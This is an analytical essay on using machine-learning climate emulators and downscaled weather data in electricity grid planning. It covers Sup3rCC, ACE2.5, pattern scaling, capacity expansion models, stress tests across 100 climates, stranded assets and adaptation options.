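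*Second-generation downscaled earth system model data using generative machine learning* (Buster, Benton and colleagues, 2025) describes several faults in the first version of Sup3rCC. The developers had corrected bias using only seven years of overlapping data and a method that could exaggerate future extremes. Considerable bias remained at 4-kilometre resolution, so users could not tell whether a difference in wind came from climate change or from the software. The network that filled in the hourly values could also pass information across only 38 grid cells, about 150 kilometres, from one day to the next. A front moving at 40 kilometres an hour covers 960 kilometres in a day, so strong fronts behaved oddly near the boundary between days.

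For the second version, released in March 2025, the developers first generate hourly data on the 100-kilometre grid, and another network then adds spatial detail. They apply quantile delta mapping before and after these steps, using 17 to 40 years of historical data for most variables. The dataset contains 400 simulated years from six climate models, five run under a medium emissions scenario and one under a very high one.

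The clearest gain is speed. The networks generate a year of data for the whole country in 24 hours on one 104-core computer. Buster and colleagues estimate that this is 283 times faster than a comparable weather model, which by that estimate would need about 6,800 computer-hours for each year. A cluster of 100 such computers could generate all 400 years in four days with the networks, compared with about three years with the weather model.

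### How well Sup3rCC works

The corrected data show little bias over the historical period, but Buster and colleagues measured most of that bias against the same historical datasets they had used for the correction. For a better test, they turned to measurements that had not been used in the correction. They compared temperature and humidity with readings from three major airports, and joint patterns among several weather variables with ground measurements from a research site in Oklahoma. Buster reports that Sup3rCC reproduces these joint patterns, including how fast the variables change together. However, large, sudden changes in solar output are too rare in the data because the networks are poor at simulating realistic cloud movement, and the daily cycle of wind is imperfect. Both flaws matter to a planner deciding how many batteries to build.

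Buster also tested the networks on two real events from 2022, a winter storm and a heatwave. He reduced historical weather to daily averages on a 93-kilometre grid, had the networks restore the detail, and compared the result with a separate 3-kilometre weather dataset. The restored storm had a similar shape and progression, but slightly weaker contrasts and too little wind along part of the front. The restored heatwave had about the right strength, and the small storms within it looked realistic but appeared in the wrong places, which is unavoidable with daily averages as input.

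This test is easier than the real task because the coarse input came from real weather, not from a climate model with its own errors. *Limitation of super-resolution machine learning approach to precipitation downscaling* describes a network trained on 12.5-kilometre rainfall from an Australian regional simulation and on the same rainfall averaged to 100 kilometres. The network reproduced both normal and heavy rain well from the averaged data. Given rainfall from an actual 100-kilometre simulation, it underestimated both and put rain in the wrong places, because it had learned to add detail but not to correct a coarse model's errors. Sup3rCC's first bias correction is meant to address this problem by adjusting how often each value occurs, but it cannot repair the coarse model's weather patterns.

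According to NREL's *Sup3rCC Examples*, the data cannot represent many events that climate models simulate poorly, including hurricanes, tornadoes, wildfires and convective storms. A utility on the Gulf Coast could use the data to study heat-driven demand but would need another source to study hurricane damage. The networks also follow the climate model's pattern of warming very closely, and Buster found that the results for Colorado sometimes contradict published research on how warming varies with altitude in the Rocky Mountains.

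Lower-income countries would face practical obstacles using these networks. The developers could train Sup3rCC because American institutions had already produced detailed national records of wind and sunlight. Anyone can download the trained networks, but NREL runs them on computers with about 100 processor cores and more than 170 gigabytes of memory, and a year of finished data takes about 200 gigabytes. The networks learned from American terrain and weather, so a ministry elsewhere would first have to test them against local measurements. The laboratory has published an application of its related wind software to Ukraine, according to NLR's *Sup3r*, so using such networks outside the United States is at least possible.

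Schneider and colleagues instead run a regional climate model at an intermediate resolution and use a generative network only for the last stage of detail. The network predicts the difference between the intermediate map and the fine one. Google Research's *Zooming in* says this makes the task easier and helps the network deal with unfamiliar conditions. The method takes more computing than using a network for the whole job, but it uses physical equations for the large jump from the global model, where the Australian network failed.

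### Pattern scaling against deep learning

The main reason to use a climate emulator is that full climate simulations are expensive. *The impact of internal variability on benchmarking deep learning climate emulators* (Lütjens, Ferrari and colleagues, 2024) estimates that simulating one 250-year emissions path five times would cost about $325,000 in rented computing. Climate scientists therefore run only a few representative paths. A planner who wants a different path, such as one based on the latest national pledges, needs an approximation.

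The simplest emulator, called pattern scaling, takes two straight-line formulas:

$$\Delta T_{\text{global}}=a\,E+b\qquad\qquad \Delta y_{\text{local}}=w\,\Delta T_{\text{global}}+c$$

*E* is the total carbon dioxide emitted so far, and *y* is the local variable. The analyst fits *w* and *c* separately for each grid box, using existing climate-model runs. If *w* is 1.4 for temperature in some region, another 0.5 °C of global warming means another 0.7 °C there. Anyone can check this arithmetic, so pattern scaling easily meets the UN University scientists' demand for interpretable models.

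Lütjens and colleagues compared pattern scaling with deep learning on ClimateBench, a standard test for emulators. Each emulator learned from one climate model's simulations of several emissions scenarios, then predicted the regional climate of 2080 to 2100 under a scenario not used in its training. The table compares pattern scaling, which has about 28,000 fitted numbers, with ClimaX, a neural network that has 108 million. It gives their errors in the regional pattern, where lower is better, and each row has its own scale.

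| Yearly average of | Pattern scaling | ClimaX |
|---|---|---|
| Temperature | 0.079 | 0.085 |
| Gap between daily high and low | 8.02 | 6.69 |
| Rainfall | 1.87 | 2.19 |
| Heavy rainfall | 2.25 | 2.68 |

The linear formula did better than ClimaX on three of the four variables. ClimaX did better on the fourth, the gap between daily highs and lows, which depends strongly on airborne particles that the linear formula ignores. ClimaX also did better on the global averages of rainfall. The two methods tied across all 12 of the test's scores.

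The success of pattern scaling, a linear method, in predicting rainfall surprised the researchers, since rainfall does not respond linearly to warming. They suspected that noise in the test data explained it. The data averaged only three runs of the climate model, so natural swings lasting a decade or more remained, and a flexible neural network can fit these swings as if emissions had caused them. To check, they compared pattern scaling with a smaller neural network, using a different climate model with 50 runs of each scenario. With three runs, pattern scaling predicted rainfall better. With about six, the two methods did equally well, and with all 50 the network's error was 5% lower. For temperature, pattern scaling did better however many runs they used, and with all 50 its error was 27% lower.

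Temperature drives most of the extra electricity demand in a warmer climate, so pattern scaling's advantage in predicting temperature is useful to grid planners. However, it predicts only yearly averages. A planner could add the predicted warming to past hourly weather, as Californian and Canadian guidance allows, but this would not produce new sequences of hot or calm days. Pattern scaling also fails where local air pollution matters, and in scenarios where the world overshoots a temperature goal and then cools.

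### Neural emulators of the atmosphere

ACE2, from the Allen Institute for Artificial Intelligence in Seattle, does produce new sequences of weather. It uses the current state of the whole atmosphere to predict the state six hours later, then uses each prediction as the input for the next. *ACE2* (Watt-Meyer, Henn and colleagues, 2024) reports that the model has 450 million parameters and simulates about 1,500 years a day. The climate model that Lütjens and colleagues priced simulates about 15 years a day on 106 computers, although it also simulates the ocean. Users must supply ACE2 with sea-surface temperatures and sea ice, which for 2050 have to come from a climate model or another emulator.

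The ACE climate emulator is trained on a reanalysis, a reconstruction of past weather that combines observations with a weather model. *Stochastic climate emulation at reduced cost with ACE2.5-ERA5* (McGibbon, Arcomano and colleagues, 24 November 2026) presents the latest version, which is a tenth the size of ACE2 and 3.2 times as fast. Its global temperature error from 1940 to 2020 is 0.05 °C, and it ran for 1,000 simulated years without drifting.

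The main change from ACE2 to ACE2.5 reduces the same blurring that the discriminator prevents in Sup3rCC. Training ACE2 to minimise squared error made it smooth out rain. ACE2.5 instead draws random samples of possible weather, and its training rewards samples that are spread like the real data. For the smallest patterns its grid can resolve, roughly 220 to 400 kilometres across, ACE2.5 retains 86% of the strength of real variations in rainfall, compared with 36% for ACE2.

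Kochkov and colleagues introduced NeuralGCM, a hybrid climate model, in 2024. A conventional program solves the equations for large-scale air movement, and a neural network approximates processes too small for the grid, such as clouds. The equations of motion hold in any climate, so only the neural network has to generalise. The hybrid is not necessarily more detailed. In *A Comparison of Uncertainty in AI and Dynamical Climate Ensembles* (2026), it ran on a grid of 2.8 degrees, or about 310 kilometres, and the modellers then downscaled its output.

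None of these emulators produces wind data for a single hilltop. The main version of ACE2.5 works on a grid of about 100 kilometres and in daily steps, so its output still needs downscaling. Emulation mostly reduces the computing needed for coarse projections, and European planners already have more projections than they can use. The UN University scientists write as though emulation would solve the problems of resolution and missing variables.

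### Are emulators "rapidly progressing in accuracy"?

United Nations University bases this statement on a 2024 review of machine learning in climate science. The Allen Institute measured both versions of its emulator in similar ways, so the two years since then are a reasonable test of the statement.

| Measure | ACE2 | ACE2.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Small-scale rainfall variation retained | 36% | 86% |
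| Error in average rainfall | baseline | 13% lower |
| Error in average near-surface temperature | baseline | about the same |
| Error in rainfall response to El Niño (mm a day per °C) | 0.47 | 0.44 |
| Tropical cyclones a year, compared with its training data | 30% too many | 8% too few |
| Year-to-year variation in global temperature | too small | too small |
| Land warming that depends wrongly on carbon dioxide | yes | yes |

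The cyclone figure for ACE2.5 comes from a six-hourly version because daily steps are too long for tracking storms. The statement holds for fine structure and speed, but the newer version has the same faults in year-to-year variation and the response to warming (the last two rows), which matter most for long-term planning.

Too little variation between years would make a grid look safer than it is. In the invented city with a one-in-ten-year temperature of 37.9 °C, an emulator that reduced the standard deviation from 1.5 to 1.2 °C would lower the estimated yearly chance of exceeding that temperature from 10% to about 5.5%. McGibbon and colleagues found the shortfall in global yearly averages, so the error in one city's hottest day could be larger or smaller. They say the spread of their results is not yet suitable for representing climate uncertainty.

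The problem with carbon dioxide appeared in a repeat of the historical simulation that held the gas at its 1940 level. The emulator still received the observed warming of the sea surface, which should have warmed the land too, but the global warming trend from 1980 to 2019 fell to roughly half the real one. The emulator had used carbon dioxide as a shortcut for predicting land temperature.

A little arithmetic explains why training on past weather invites this. Suppose that over some decades the sea surface warmed by 0.6 °C, carbon dioxide rose by 80 parts per million and the land warmed by 1.2 °C. A model of the form

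$$\Delta T_{\text{land}}=a\,\Delta T_{\text{sea}}+b\,\Delta\text{CO}_2$$

fits perfectly with *a* = 2 and *b* = 0, and equally well with *a* = 0 and *b* = 0.015. The record cannot separate the two because both causes rose together. Now suppose the sea warms by another 0.6 °C while carbon dioxide stays level. One version predicts 1.2 °C of further warming on land and the other predicts none. In scenarios where gas and sea temperature keep rising in the old proportion, the mistake may do little harm for a decade or two. It would mislead a planner who compared a path of deep emissions cuts with one of continued growth.

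Leaving carbon dioxide out, however, can make a model underestimate warming. The organisers of AIMIP, the first systematic comparison of AI climate models, barred it as an input because they feared this kind of overfitting. Each model had to simulate 1979 to 2024 from sea-surface temperatures and sea ice. *AIMIP Phase 1* (Henn, Bretherton and colleagues, 2026) found that the AI models reproduced the historical climate as well as a conventional model did, but that some underestimated the warming trend. *Variable Masking for Climate Emulation in ACE* (2026) reports that an earlier version of ACE2 was among those that struggled to learn the trend. It proposes hiding some variables during training so that the network cannot rely on any single one.

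The organisers also tested the models with the sea surface uniformly 2 °C and 4 °C warmer, conditions that were in none of the models' training data. Models that had agreed closely about the past made different predictions for a warmer world, so a planner could not have used the historical scores to choose between them. *Artificial intelligence pathways from weather to climate* (2026), a review published in October, similarly warns that a low error in short-range forecasts does not guarantee the right response to warming.

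Given that evidence, it would be premature to require planners to use neural emulators in official capacity planning. A regulator would also have to reconcile a network of tens or hundreds of millions of parameters with the UN University scientists' own rule against opaque deep learning.

### Extremes that nobody has recorded

Grids fail in weather that is rare or unprecedented in the local record, so it matters whether AI can predict events stronger than any in its training data. Sun, Hassanzadeh and colleagues tested this in *Can AI weather models predict out-of-distribution gray swan tropical cyclones?* (2025). They retrained the weather model FourCastNet without any Category 3 to 5 tropical cyclones in its data, then used it to forecast Category 5 storms. It still forecast ordinary weather well but could not forecast the Category 5 storms accurately. When they removed strong storms from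 only one ocean basin, the model forecast them there with some skill, apparently because it had learned from strong storms in other basins.

The same pattern appeared in a real storm in April 2024, when Dubai had about twice as much rain as any storm in the region had produced in the training data. Google's GraphCast forecast the event eight days ahead. *Predicting beyond training data via extrapolation versus translocation* (Sun et al., 2025) attributes this to "translocation", meaning that the model had learned from similar or stronger storms in other parts of the world. The paper found no sign that the model had extrapolated from the region's weaker storms. The University of Chicago presented its work on learning from other regions in *AI Weather Models Can Predict Unprecedented Extreme Events* (Institute for Climate and Sustainable Growth, October 2026).

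A model trained on the whole world therefore has an advantage over one trained on a single city. A 45 °C day would be new to most of northern Europe, but a global model can learn from data for Arizona, where such days are ordinary. This advantage disappears in places already among the hottest on Earth because no other region can supply the missing examples, which is also why climate analogs fail in Phoenix.

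These tests also concern forecasts, which start from the real atmosphere a few days before the event, when the conditions for a storm may already be forming. A planner, however, needs to know how often such storms will occur in the 2040s. A model could forecast every storm well and still produce too many or too few when it runs freely for decades.

### Making extrapolation easier

One solution is to train on climate simulations, which include warmer worlds that the historical record does not. *GCMagicc v1* (Meinshausen, Meinshausen and colleagues, 2026) describes GCMagicc, an emulator released in September and trained on 32 climate models as well as reanalysis. The training data include experiments in which modellers abruptly quadrupled carbon dioxide, or changed only greenhouse gases or only airborne particles. These experiments separate causes that rose together in the real world. A future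 3 °C warmer lies within the range of the training data, so the emulator has to interpolate between simulated climates rather than extrapolate from the observed one.

Meinshausen and colleagues argue that machine learning will most likely continue to need physics-based climate models for this reason, and they present their emulator, GCMagicc, as a complement to those models. It can generate large sets of projections for new emissions scenarios without retraining or specialised chips. They compared it with 14 other emulators and methods on seven requirements for studying drought and found that none of the others met all seven. GCMagicc only partly meets one, because the slow natural swings it simulates do not yet match those in observations or full climate models. At the edges of the IPCC's assessed warming range, its global temperatures are also off by up to 0.46 °C in some scenarios. It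 could help a planner choose which futures to examine, but it produces monthly values, so it could not supply the hourly weather.

Experts can also choose inputs whose relations to the outcome hold in any climate. Air at 38 °C can hold about 18% more water vapour than air at 35 °C, so in a warmer climate a network that takes the absolute amount of vapour as an input will receive values outside the range it was trained on. Relative humidity, the amount of vapour as a share of the maximum, still runs from 0 to 100%. In *Climate-invariant machine learning*, Beucler, Gentine and colleagues (2024) made substitutions of this kind in networks that represent small-scale atmospheric processes, and the networks stayed accurate across a much wider range of climates. This is the kind of improvement the UN University scientists hope expert knowledge will bring, and it is larger than the improvement from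 choosing weather variables in the Midwestern demand models.

Neither approach removes the errors of the climate models that supply the training data. An emulator trained on simulations that warm too fast will reproduce that error, which is known as the "hot model" problem. GCMagicc limits it by taking global warming from a simpler model matched to the IPCC's assessment, but errors in how each region responds can remain. Sup3rCC also inherits the global trend from its six parent climate models. In some places, some of these models project that wind will rise by mid-century and others that it will fall, and the networks carry this disagreement into the much more detailed data that planners use.

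## Deciding what to build when the future climate is uncertain

Better weather data is useful to planners only if it changes what they build. They usually make that choice with a capacity expansion model, an optimisation program that searches for the cheapest set of power plants, storage and lines that can meet future demand.

### How a capacity expansion model works

In its simplest form, the program finds the values of *x*, *g* and *u* that minimise

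$$\sum_k c_k x_k+\sum_t w_t\Bigl(\sum_k v_k\,g_{k,t}+V u_t\Bigr)$$

subject to

$$\sum_k g_{k,t}+u_t=d_t\qquad\text{and}\qquad 0\le g_{k,t}\le a_{k,t}\,x_k$$

The capacity of technology *k* is *x_k*, and its annual cost per megawatt is *c_k*. In hour *t*, *g* is the output of each technology, *v* is its fuel and running cost, and *d* is demand. Unmet demand, *u*, carries a high penalty *V*. The availability *a* is the share of its capacity that a technology can use in that hour, such as 0 for solar at night. Each modelled hour represents *w* real hours.

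Weather affects the answer through *d* and *a*. Planners must also supply the cost of each technology, fuel prices and the existing fleet. *Optimization Under Uncertainty for Energy Infrastructure Planning* (Khorramfar, Brenner and colleagues, 2026) lists common additions, including limits on where developers can build, flows between regions, storage, emissions caps and a reserve margin. Most programs simplify the physics of power lines because the exact equations are too hard to solve at this scale.

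Suppose a backup gas turbine costs $100,000 per megawatt each year and the penalty for unmet demand is $10,000 per megawatt-hour. If we ignore fuel costs, another megawatt is worth building if it would prevent a shortage in more than ten hours a year. A region with 15 such hours, all in one hot week, should therefore build it.

The planner can still get the wrong answer by modelling too little weather. Suppose the program covers four sample weeks, each standing for 13 real ones. If the sample leaves out the hot week, the program finds no shortage and adds nothing. If the sample includes it, the program counts that week's 15 hours of shortage 13 times, for a total of 195 hours a year, and adds far too much.

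### Why the programs use so little weather

An optimization program with 50 regions, ten technologies and 8,760 hours has nearly 4.4 million output decisions for a single weather year. Storage links each hour to the next, and a plant built for one weather year exists in all the others, so planners cannot solve each year separately and average the answers. According to Hobbs, in *Some Methods for Generation & Grid Optimization Under Long-Run Uncertainties*, they have solved problems with 100 million variables or more by splitting them into linked pieces. At 4.4 million per year, 100 million variables would cover about 23 weather years, without any variation in fuel prices or policies.

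Sundar, Lehner and colleagues point out in *Identifying Robust Decarbonization Pathways for the Western U.S. Electric Power System* that planners tend to use a few weeks from one weather year. Many programs also assume a single future. Khorramfar and colleagues give three reasons: planners often lack probabilities for the alternatives, a good central estimate can give acceptable results, and, most importantly, solving for one future is much quicker.

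Machine learning can help planners choose which weeks of weather to model. A clustering algorithm groups weeks with similar demand, wind and sunshine, then picks a typical week from each group. This works well for estimating average fuel costs but badly for shortages, because the algorithm may group a dangerous week with weeks that are only hot and then discard it. Planners can instead run a crude, fast model of the grid on every week, sample the expensive weeks more often, and reduce their weights so that the averages stay correct.

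Machine learning can also replace a slow calculation with a surrogate, a fast model that engineers train on the slow one's inputs and outputs. Hobbs describes a neural network that estimates the cheapest way to run 3,526 generators on a network with 30,000 connection points, followed by a step that repairs any answers outside the grid's limits. It takes 11.1 milliseconds, compared with 4,746 for a conventional solver. Sampling the inputs took 63 hours and training took 20 minutes, so a planner would need about 48,000 solutions before the time saved exceeded the preparation time.

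A surrogate is safest when used to choose which weather years to simulate in full. European planners could use one to rank all 2,064 projected weather years in their database, then run the full simulation on the 50 that look worst. Wrongly flagging a harmless year would waste some computing time, but missing a dangerous one would leave a hidden weakness in the plan, so they should also simulate some years chosen at random. They would need to train the surrogate on many different mixes of power plants, since a windless week matters much more to a grid with many wind farms.

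The June 2026 briefing *Governing Artificial Intelligence for Energy Planning and Transition* says AI can help planners work faster and explore uncertainty more widely while they keep using physics-based models.

### Testing plans against 100 climates

Sundar and colleagues (2024) tested what happens when planners prepare for one future climate and a different one occurs. They studied the electricity system of the western United States, divided into five regions, and required every plan to cut carbon dioxide emissions by 60% between 2022 and 2040.

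The researchers took their weather data from one climate model, which was run 100 times from slightly different starting conditions. All the runs followed the same high-emissions path, which warms the world by 1.65 °C above pre-industrial levels by 2040. The runs differ because of natural variability, which they identify as the main source of climate uncertainty before 2050. For example, a dry, still, hot year might fall in 2040 in one run and in 2037 in another.

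The researchers picked five runs that covered a range of warming and humidity, and used a capacity expansion model to find the cheapest plan for each. The model worked in two-year steps from 2023 and could add wind, solar, gas plants with or without carbon capture, and transmission lines between regions. The plans reached 34 to 46 gigawatts of wind and 103 to 129 gigawatts of solar by 2040.

They then simulated the year 2040 for every plan in each of the 100 climates, for a total of 500 simulations. Temperature determined demand and how often thermal plants broke down, and runoff determined hydropower. The program dispatched the plants at the lowest cost.

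All five plans ran short of electricity in at least one climate. In California, the worst plan had a shortfall of up to 286 gigawatt-hours in a year, while the others ranged from none to 100. Just 3% of the climates accounted for half of California's total shortfall, and 79% accounted for none of it. The worst days combined high demand with little hydropower, wind and sunshine.

The climate also affected emissions, because operators burn more gas in bad years. One plan exceeded its emissions cap in 70% of the climates and another in 20%. Emissions could exceed the cap by up to 28%. A plan that meets its cap in the weather its designers assumed may therefore exceed it in practice.

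The plan with the most capacity did best. Its median total cost was between 1% lower and 3% higher than those of the alternatives, and it fell short in only one climate by the researchers' combined measure for the five regions. That measure adds up each region's worst day, so a surplus in one region can hide a shortage in another.

The researchers then made a sixth plan for the climate that caused the largest failures in California. This plan had more solar and gas and less wind, and no region had shortages in any of the 100 climates. Between 2023 and 2040, it cost about $10 billion more than the next most expensive plan, a difference the researchers put at roughly 5%.

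The five climates originally chosen did not include the dangerous one. They were chosen by average warming and humidity, but the danger came from heat, low river flow and weak wind combining in one year. A planner who picks a "hot", a "medium" and a "cool" projection could easily miss such a year too, so it is safer to choose weather scenarios by their effect on the grid.

Several limits make the 5% figure uncertain. The climate data were daily, so the researchers could not model the loss of solar power at night or batteries charging and discharging within a day. They note that this could bias the plans towards solar. They used only one climate model, and their demand formula left out new heat pumps and air conditioners. The test was also easy for the sixth plan, because one of the 100 climates was the one it was made for and the rest came from the same model.

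Avoiding every shortage may also be too strict a goal. The American standard of one day of shortage in ten years would allow about ten such days in 100 simulated versions of 2040. A planner using that standard might have accepted the best of the original five plans and saved the $10 billion. Still, hourly data would probably show shortages that don't appear in daily averages.

The study supports the UN University scientists' call for forward-looking planning, but the improvement did not depend on AI. The researchers used a conventional climate model, simple regressions for demand and hydropower, and many simulations. A regulator could require the same kind of stress test without specifying how planners generate the weather data.

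### Who pays when the plan is wrong

In its press release, United Nations University presents failing to plan for climate change as a fiscal problem more than a technical one. Planners can lose money by building too little or by building the wrong things.

When a region has too little capacity, its utilities buy emergency power at very high prices, and if none is available, customers lose power. During the Texas freeze of February 2021, the wholesale price stayed at its cap of $9,000 per megawatt-hour for days. Brazos Electric, a cooperative that supplied rural utilities, filed for bankruptcy after receiving a bill of about $2 billion. Climate projections would not have prevented this, but a heatwave that pushes demand above a region's capacity would cause losses in the same way.

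Building too much, or in the wrong place, leads to stranded assets. Suppose a utility buys a $10 million transformer and spreads the cost evenly over 40 years. If repeated flooding forces it to abandon the site after 20 years, it still has $5 million to pay for equipment that no longer brings in revenue.

The UN University scientists say that planning with old weather data leads to an accumulation of stranded assets, but underestimating heat is more likely to have the opposite effect. A planner who underestimates summer demand builds too few power plants, and the existing ones then run more often and earn more. Old data could still strand a dam on a drying river, a power station whose cooling water gets too warm, a coastal substation, or plants built for cold spells that become rarer. These risks depend on the site and affect only part of the grid.

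Who bears the loss depends on who owns the equipment. A regulated utility can usually recover the cost of approved investments from its customers, even if the investments turn out badly. In a competitive market, the plant's owner and its lenders lose money. If the state owns the utility or has guaranteed its debts, taxpayers pay, and in a small country the loss can affect the national budget. The word "fiscal" is most accurate for these state-owned and state-backed utilities, which include many borrowers from development banks.

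A regulated utility that earns a return on everything it builds has a reason to prefer the hottest climate projection, because it could justify building more. A regulator who requires forward-looking data therefore has to check for overbuilding as well as underbuilding.

### How long the equipment lasts

The UN University scientists' figure of 15 to 20 years fits the life of a large battery, but much of the grid lasts longer. The table shows how long different parts of the grid typically last and how much the land would warm in that time if the recent rate of about 0.3 °C a decade continued.

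| Equipment | Typical life in years | Warming over that life |
|---|---|---|
| Large battery | 15 | 0.5 °C |
| Wind farm | 20 to 30 | 0.6 to 0.9 °C |
| Solar farm | 25 to 35 | 0.8 to 1.1 °C |
| Transformer | 40 or more | 1.2 °C or more |
| High-voltage overhead line | up to 80 to 100 | up to 2.4 to 3 °C |

Some wind farms also last only 20 years, but solar farms usually last longer. Climate change matters least for the equipment with the shortest life, because its owner will soon choose a replacement using newer information.

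Investors may still give the later decades little weight. At a discount rate of 5% a year, a loss of $100 million in 60 years counts as about $5 million today. Serious physical risk late in a line's life can therefore have little effect on the financial case for building it, so a regulator who wants tall towers or heat-tolerant wires may have to require them.

### Has anyone measured the losses?

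United Nations University predicts stranded assets in its brief but gives no figure for them. The western US study comes close to measuring the cost of planning for the wrong climate, but all of its plans used projected weather, so it does not measure the cost of relying on old records.

To measure the losses directly, researchers would need to make two plans for the same grid, one using past weather and one using climate projections, and compare the costs of construction, fuel, outages and abandoned equipment under each over the same set of future years. They could also make a plan using only the projections available in 2005 and check whether it would have done better by 2025. Until someone does this for several grids, the size of the losses is unknown, and a development bank cannot tell whether they justify a new condition on its loans.

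### Paying to keep an option open

Planners can sometimes avoid committing to one forecast. Suppose a utility is building a substation and does not know whether its region will pass some threshold of extreme heat during the equipment's life. It has three choices, with later costs already discounted to today's money:

- Build for the old climate at a cost of 100, and pay another 30 for emergency replacements if the region passes the threshold.
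- Build for the warmer climate now at a cost of 108.
- Build for the old climate but buy extra land and stronger foundations, at a cost of 102, and add a second transformer for 10 if it becomes necessary.

If *p* is the chance of passing the threshold, the expected costs are

$$\text{old climate: }100+30p\qquad \text{warmer climate: }108\qquad \text{option: }102+10p$$

The option is cheapest when *p* is between 0.1 and 0.6. Below 0.1, the extra land and foundations are probably a waste of money. Above 0.6, the utility will probably need the second transformer and should install it now. At *p* = 0.3, building for the old climate costs 109, building for the warmer one 108, and keeping the option 105.

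A more precise climate projection is worth less to a utility that has this option. If a new emulator changed the estimate of *p* from 0.3 to 0.4, the best choice would stay the same. Even a perfect forecast, made before construction, would lower the expected cost only from 105 to 102.4. Without the option, the same forecast would lower it from 108 to 102.4, more than twice the saving. The UN University scientists recommend both flexible plans and AI emulators, but planners gain less from an emulator when their plan is more flexible.

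Some planners think it is unrealistic to put a number on *p*. The Clean Air Task Force, an environmental group, calls this situation deep uncertainty in *The need for deep uncertainty analysis in energy policy and planning* (2023). Planners can then compare outcomes without probabilities, for example by looking at regret, the difference between what a choice costs and what the best choice would have cost in the same future.

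| Choice | Cost if the threshold is not passed | Cost if it is passed | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old climate | 100 | 130 | 22 |
| Warmer climate | 108 | 108 | 8 |
| Option | 102 | 112 | 4 |

The option has the smallest possible regret. But a planner who wants the lowest cost in the worst case would build for the warmer climate, because 108 is less than 112. Planners could call either choice "robust", so a regulator who requires robust plans has to say which measure to use.

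According to CATF, planners seldom use such methods because the methods take too long, produce complicated results and make politicians look less certain. Faster software would reduce the time needed but would not solve the other two problems.

### The same calculation for a whole grid

Stochastic programming extends this arithmetic to a real grid. The program chooses what to build now, before anyone knows which future will occur, and what to build later in each future:

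$$\min\ C_1x_1+\sum_s P_s\,C_2\,x_{2,s}$$

Here *x*₁ is what planners build now, *x*₂,ₛ is what they build and how they run the grid later if future *s* occurs, *P_s* is the probability of that future, and the *C* terms are costs.

Hobbs tested this method on transmission in the western United States, using eight futures that differed in 11 factors, including fuel prices, carbon prices, demand growth and the amount of hydropower. The first set of lines cost $5.31 billion under a conventional plan for a single middle future and $5.24 billion under the plan for all eight. The second plan included partly different lines, with some delayed and others expanded as insurance. Planning the first lines for all eight futures saved an expected $1.675 billion. That is about 0.25% of the total cost of the system, which Hobbs puts at about $670 billion, but almost a third of the cost of those lines.

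In a related test, Hobbs and colleagues planned the lines using five futures and then tested them in 15 others not used in the planning. Overall, these lines did better than lines chosen for a single future. Hobbs also found that planning for several futures changed the first decisions about lines far more than any of the other improvements tested, such as modelling more hours or modelling the physics of the network in more detail.

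The study did not model warming, although its high and low hydropower cases resemble wet and dry climates. Still, it suggests that a planner with limited computing time should add more long-run futures before finer weather detail. The method is also practical outside rich countries. In 2025, a World Bank team that included Hobbs tested power plans for Bangladesh against many futures, adjusted later decisions where a plan did badly, and picked the plan whose worst outcome was least harmful.

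### Adaptation pathways and the timing of reviews

An adaptation pathway is a chain of such options. Planners take a small step now, choose what to monitor, and agree which readings will trigger the next step. The best-known example is the Thames Estuary 2100 plan, which the UK Environment Agency published in 2012 to protect London from flooding. It covers possible rises of up to 2.7 metres in extreme water levels without committing the government to defences for the largest rise.

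The agency tracks ten indicators, including sea level and the condition of the flood walls, and does a full review every ten years. After the first review, it brought the next raising of the defences upstream of the Thames Barrier forward from 2065 to 2050. It now plans to decide by 2040 how to upgrade or replace the barrier, so that the work can be finished by 2070. The signal has to come early because the decision is needed 30 years before the work is due to be finished.

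In the substation example, a signal that comes too late leaves the utility with the emergency cost of 30 even though it has already paid for the option. If *q* is the chance of a late signal, the expected cost of the option becomes

$$102+p\,(10+20q)$$

At *p* = 0.3, the option is no better than building for the warmer climate once *q* reaches 0.5. If *q* is above 0.625, the option is never the cheapest choice, whatever the chance of warming.

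Extremely hot days are an unreliable sign of whether the climate has warmed. In the invented city, one degree of warming raises the yearly chance of a day above 37.9 °C from 10% to 27%. A utility might act if at least three years out of ten have such a day, which happens in only 53% of decades after the warming and in 7% of decades without it. Including the cost of both failing to act and acting needlessly, the option costs about 108.3, slightly more than building for the warmer climate at once.

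A better trigger is the average temperature of each year's hottest day. If the utility acts when the ten-year average is half a degree above the old average, it detects the warming 85% of the time and has a false alarm 15% of the time. The option then costs about 107 and is worthwhile again. Climate projections could give an earlier warning, so the UN University scientists have good reason to want planners to update the projections regularly.

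The scientists do not suggest how often regulators should hold these reviews, what they should measure, or which results should change a plan. Unless regulators agree on those triggers in advance, each review can become a new political argument. Frequent reviews are possible, since Australia's electricity market operator already revises its national grid plan every two years, but a transmission line that takes a decade to build would go through five of them before it opened.

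Investors have reason to worry about this, and they ask for a higher return if they fear that a regulator will change the rules. For a project financed over 30 years, raising the interest rate from 6% to 6.25% increases the yearly payments by about 2.7%. That would cancel nearly all of the option's advantage at *p* = 0.3, which was 3 out of 108.

The solution is to let reviews change future decisions but not the payments for existing equipment. A review can change the design temperature for the next substation or bring forward a second transformer. In the early 2010s, Spain cut payments to solar and wind farms that were already running, and investors brought dozens of arbitration claims. The UN University scientists say their reviews should protect past investments, but a regulator would need to write that protection into the rules.

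### What the Genesis Mission has delivered

The largest current programme for AI in grid planning is part of the Genesis Mission, which the US government launched in November 2025 to speed up research with AI. The Department of Energy's *Scaling the Grid to Power the American Economy* sets targets of making grid decisions 20 to 100 times faster and improving the cost and reliability of electricity by at least 10%.

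So far, the grid projects have mostly produced plans. The Department of Energy chose its first 278 Genesis Mission projects in July 2026, but its *Secretary of Energy Chris Wright Announces First Genesis Mission Projects Selected* (2026) warned that selection did not guarantee funding. By October the total was 297, according to the department's *Energy Department Announces New Genesis Mission Awards to Advance Super Intelligence* (2026). Pacific Northwest National Laboratory's *Genesis Mission Awards to Accelerate AI Integration Across PNNL Science Mission* (2026), which lists a project on power system planning, describes the first phase as a search for promising approaches and a test of whether they work.

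One of the July projects is close to what the UN University scientists propose. A team led by Arizona State University will develop an AI system to identify which of thousands of combinations of demand, technology and extreme weather most threaten reliability. Renee Obringer, the brief's lead author, is one of the project's co-principal investigators, according to ASU News' *ASU awarded DOE Genesis Mission grant for electrical grid reliability research* (2026), so she has a professional interest in the kind of tool that the brief would make compulsory. If the system works, it could find the rare, damaging years that Sundar and colleagues found only by running 500 simulations.

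The biggest grid project with published figures is GridFM, a model that approximates power flow calculations, which determine how much current each line carries. Brookhaven National Laboratory's *Brookhaven Lab to Lead $14M AI Project for Nation's Electric Grid* describes a three-year, $14.2 million effort to run a billion simulations in 24 hours.

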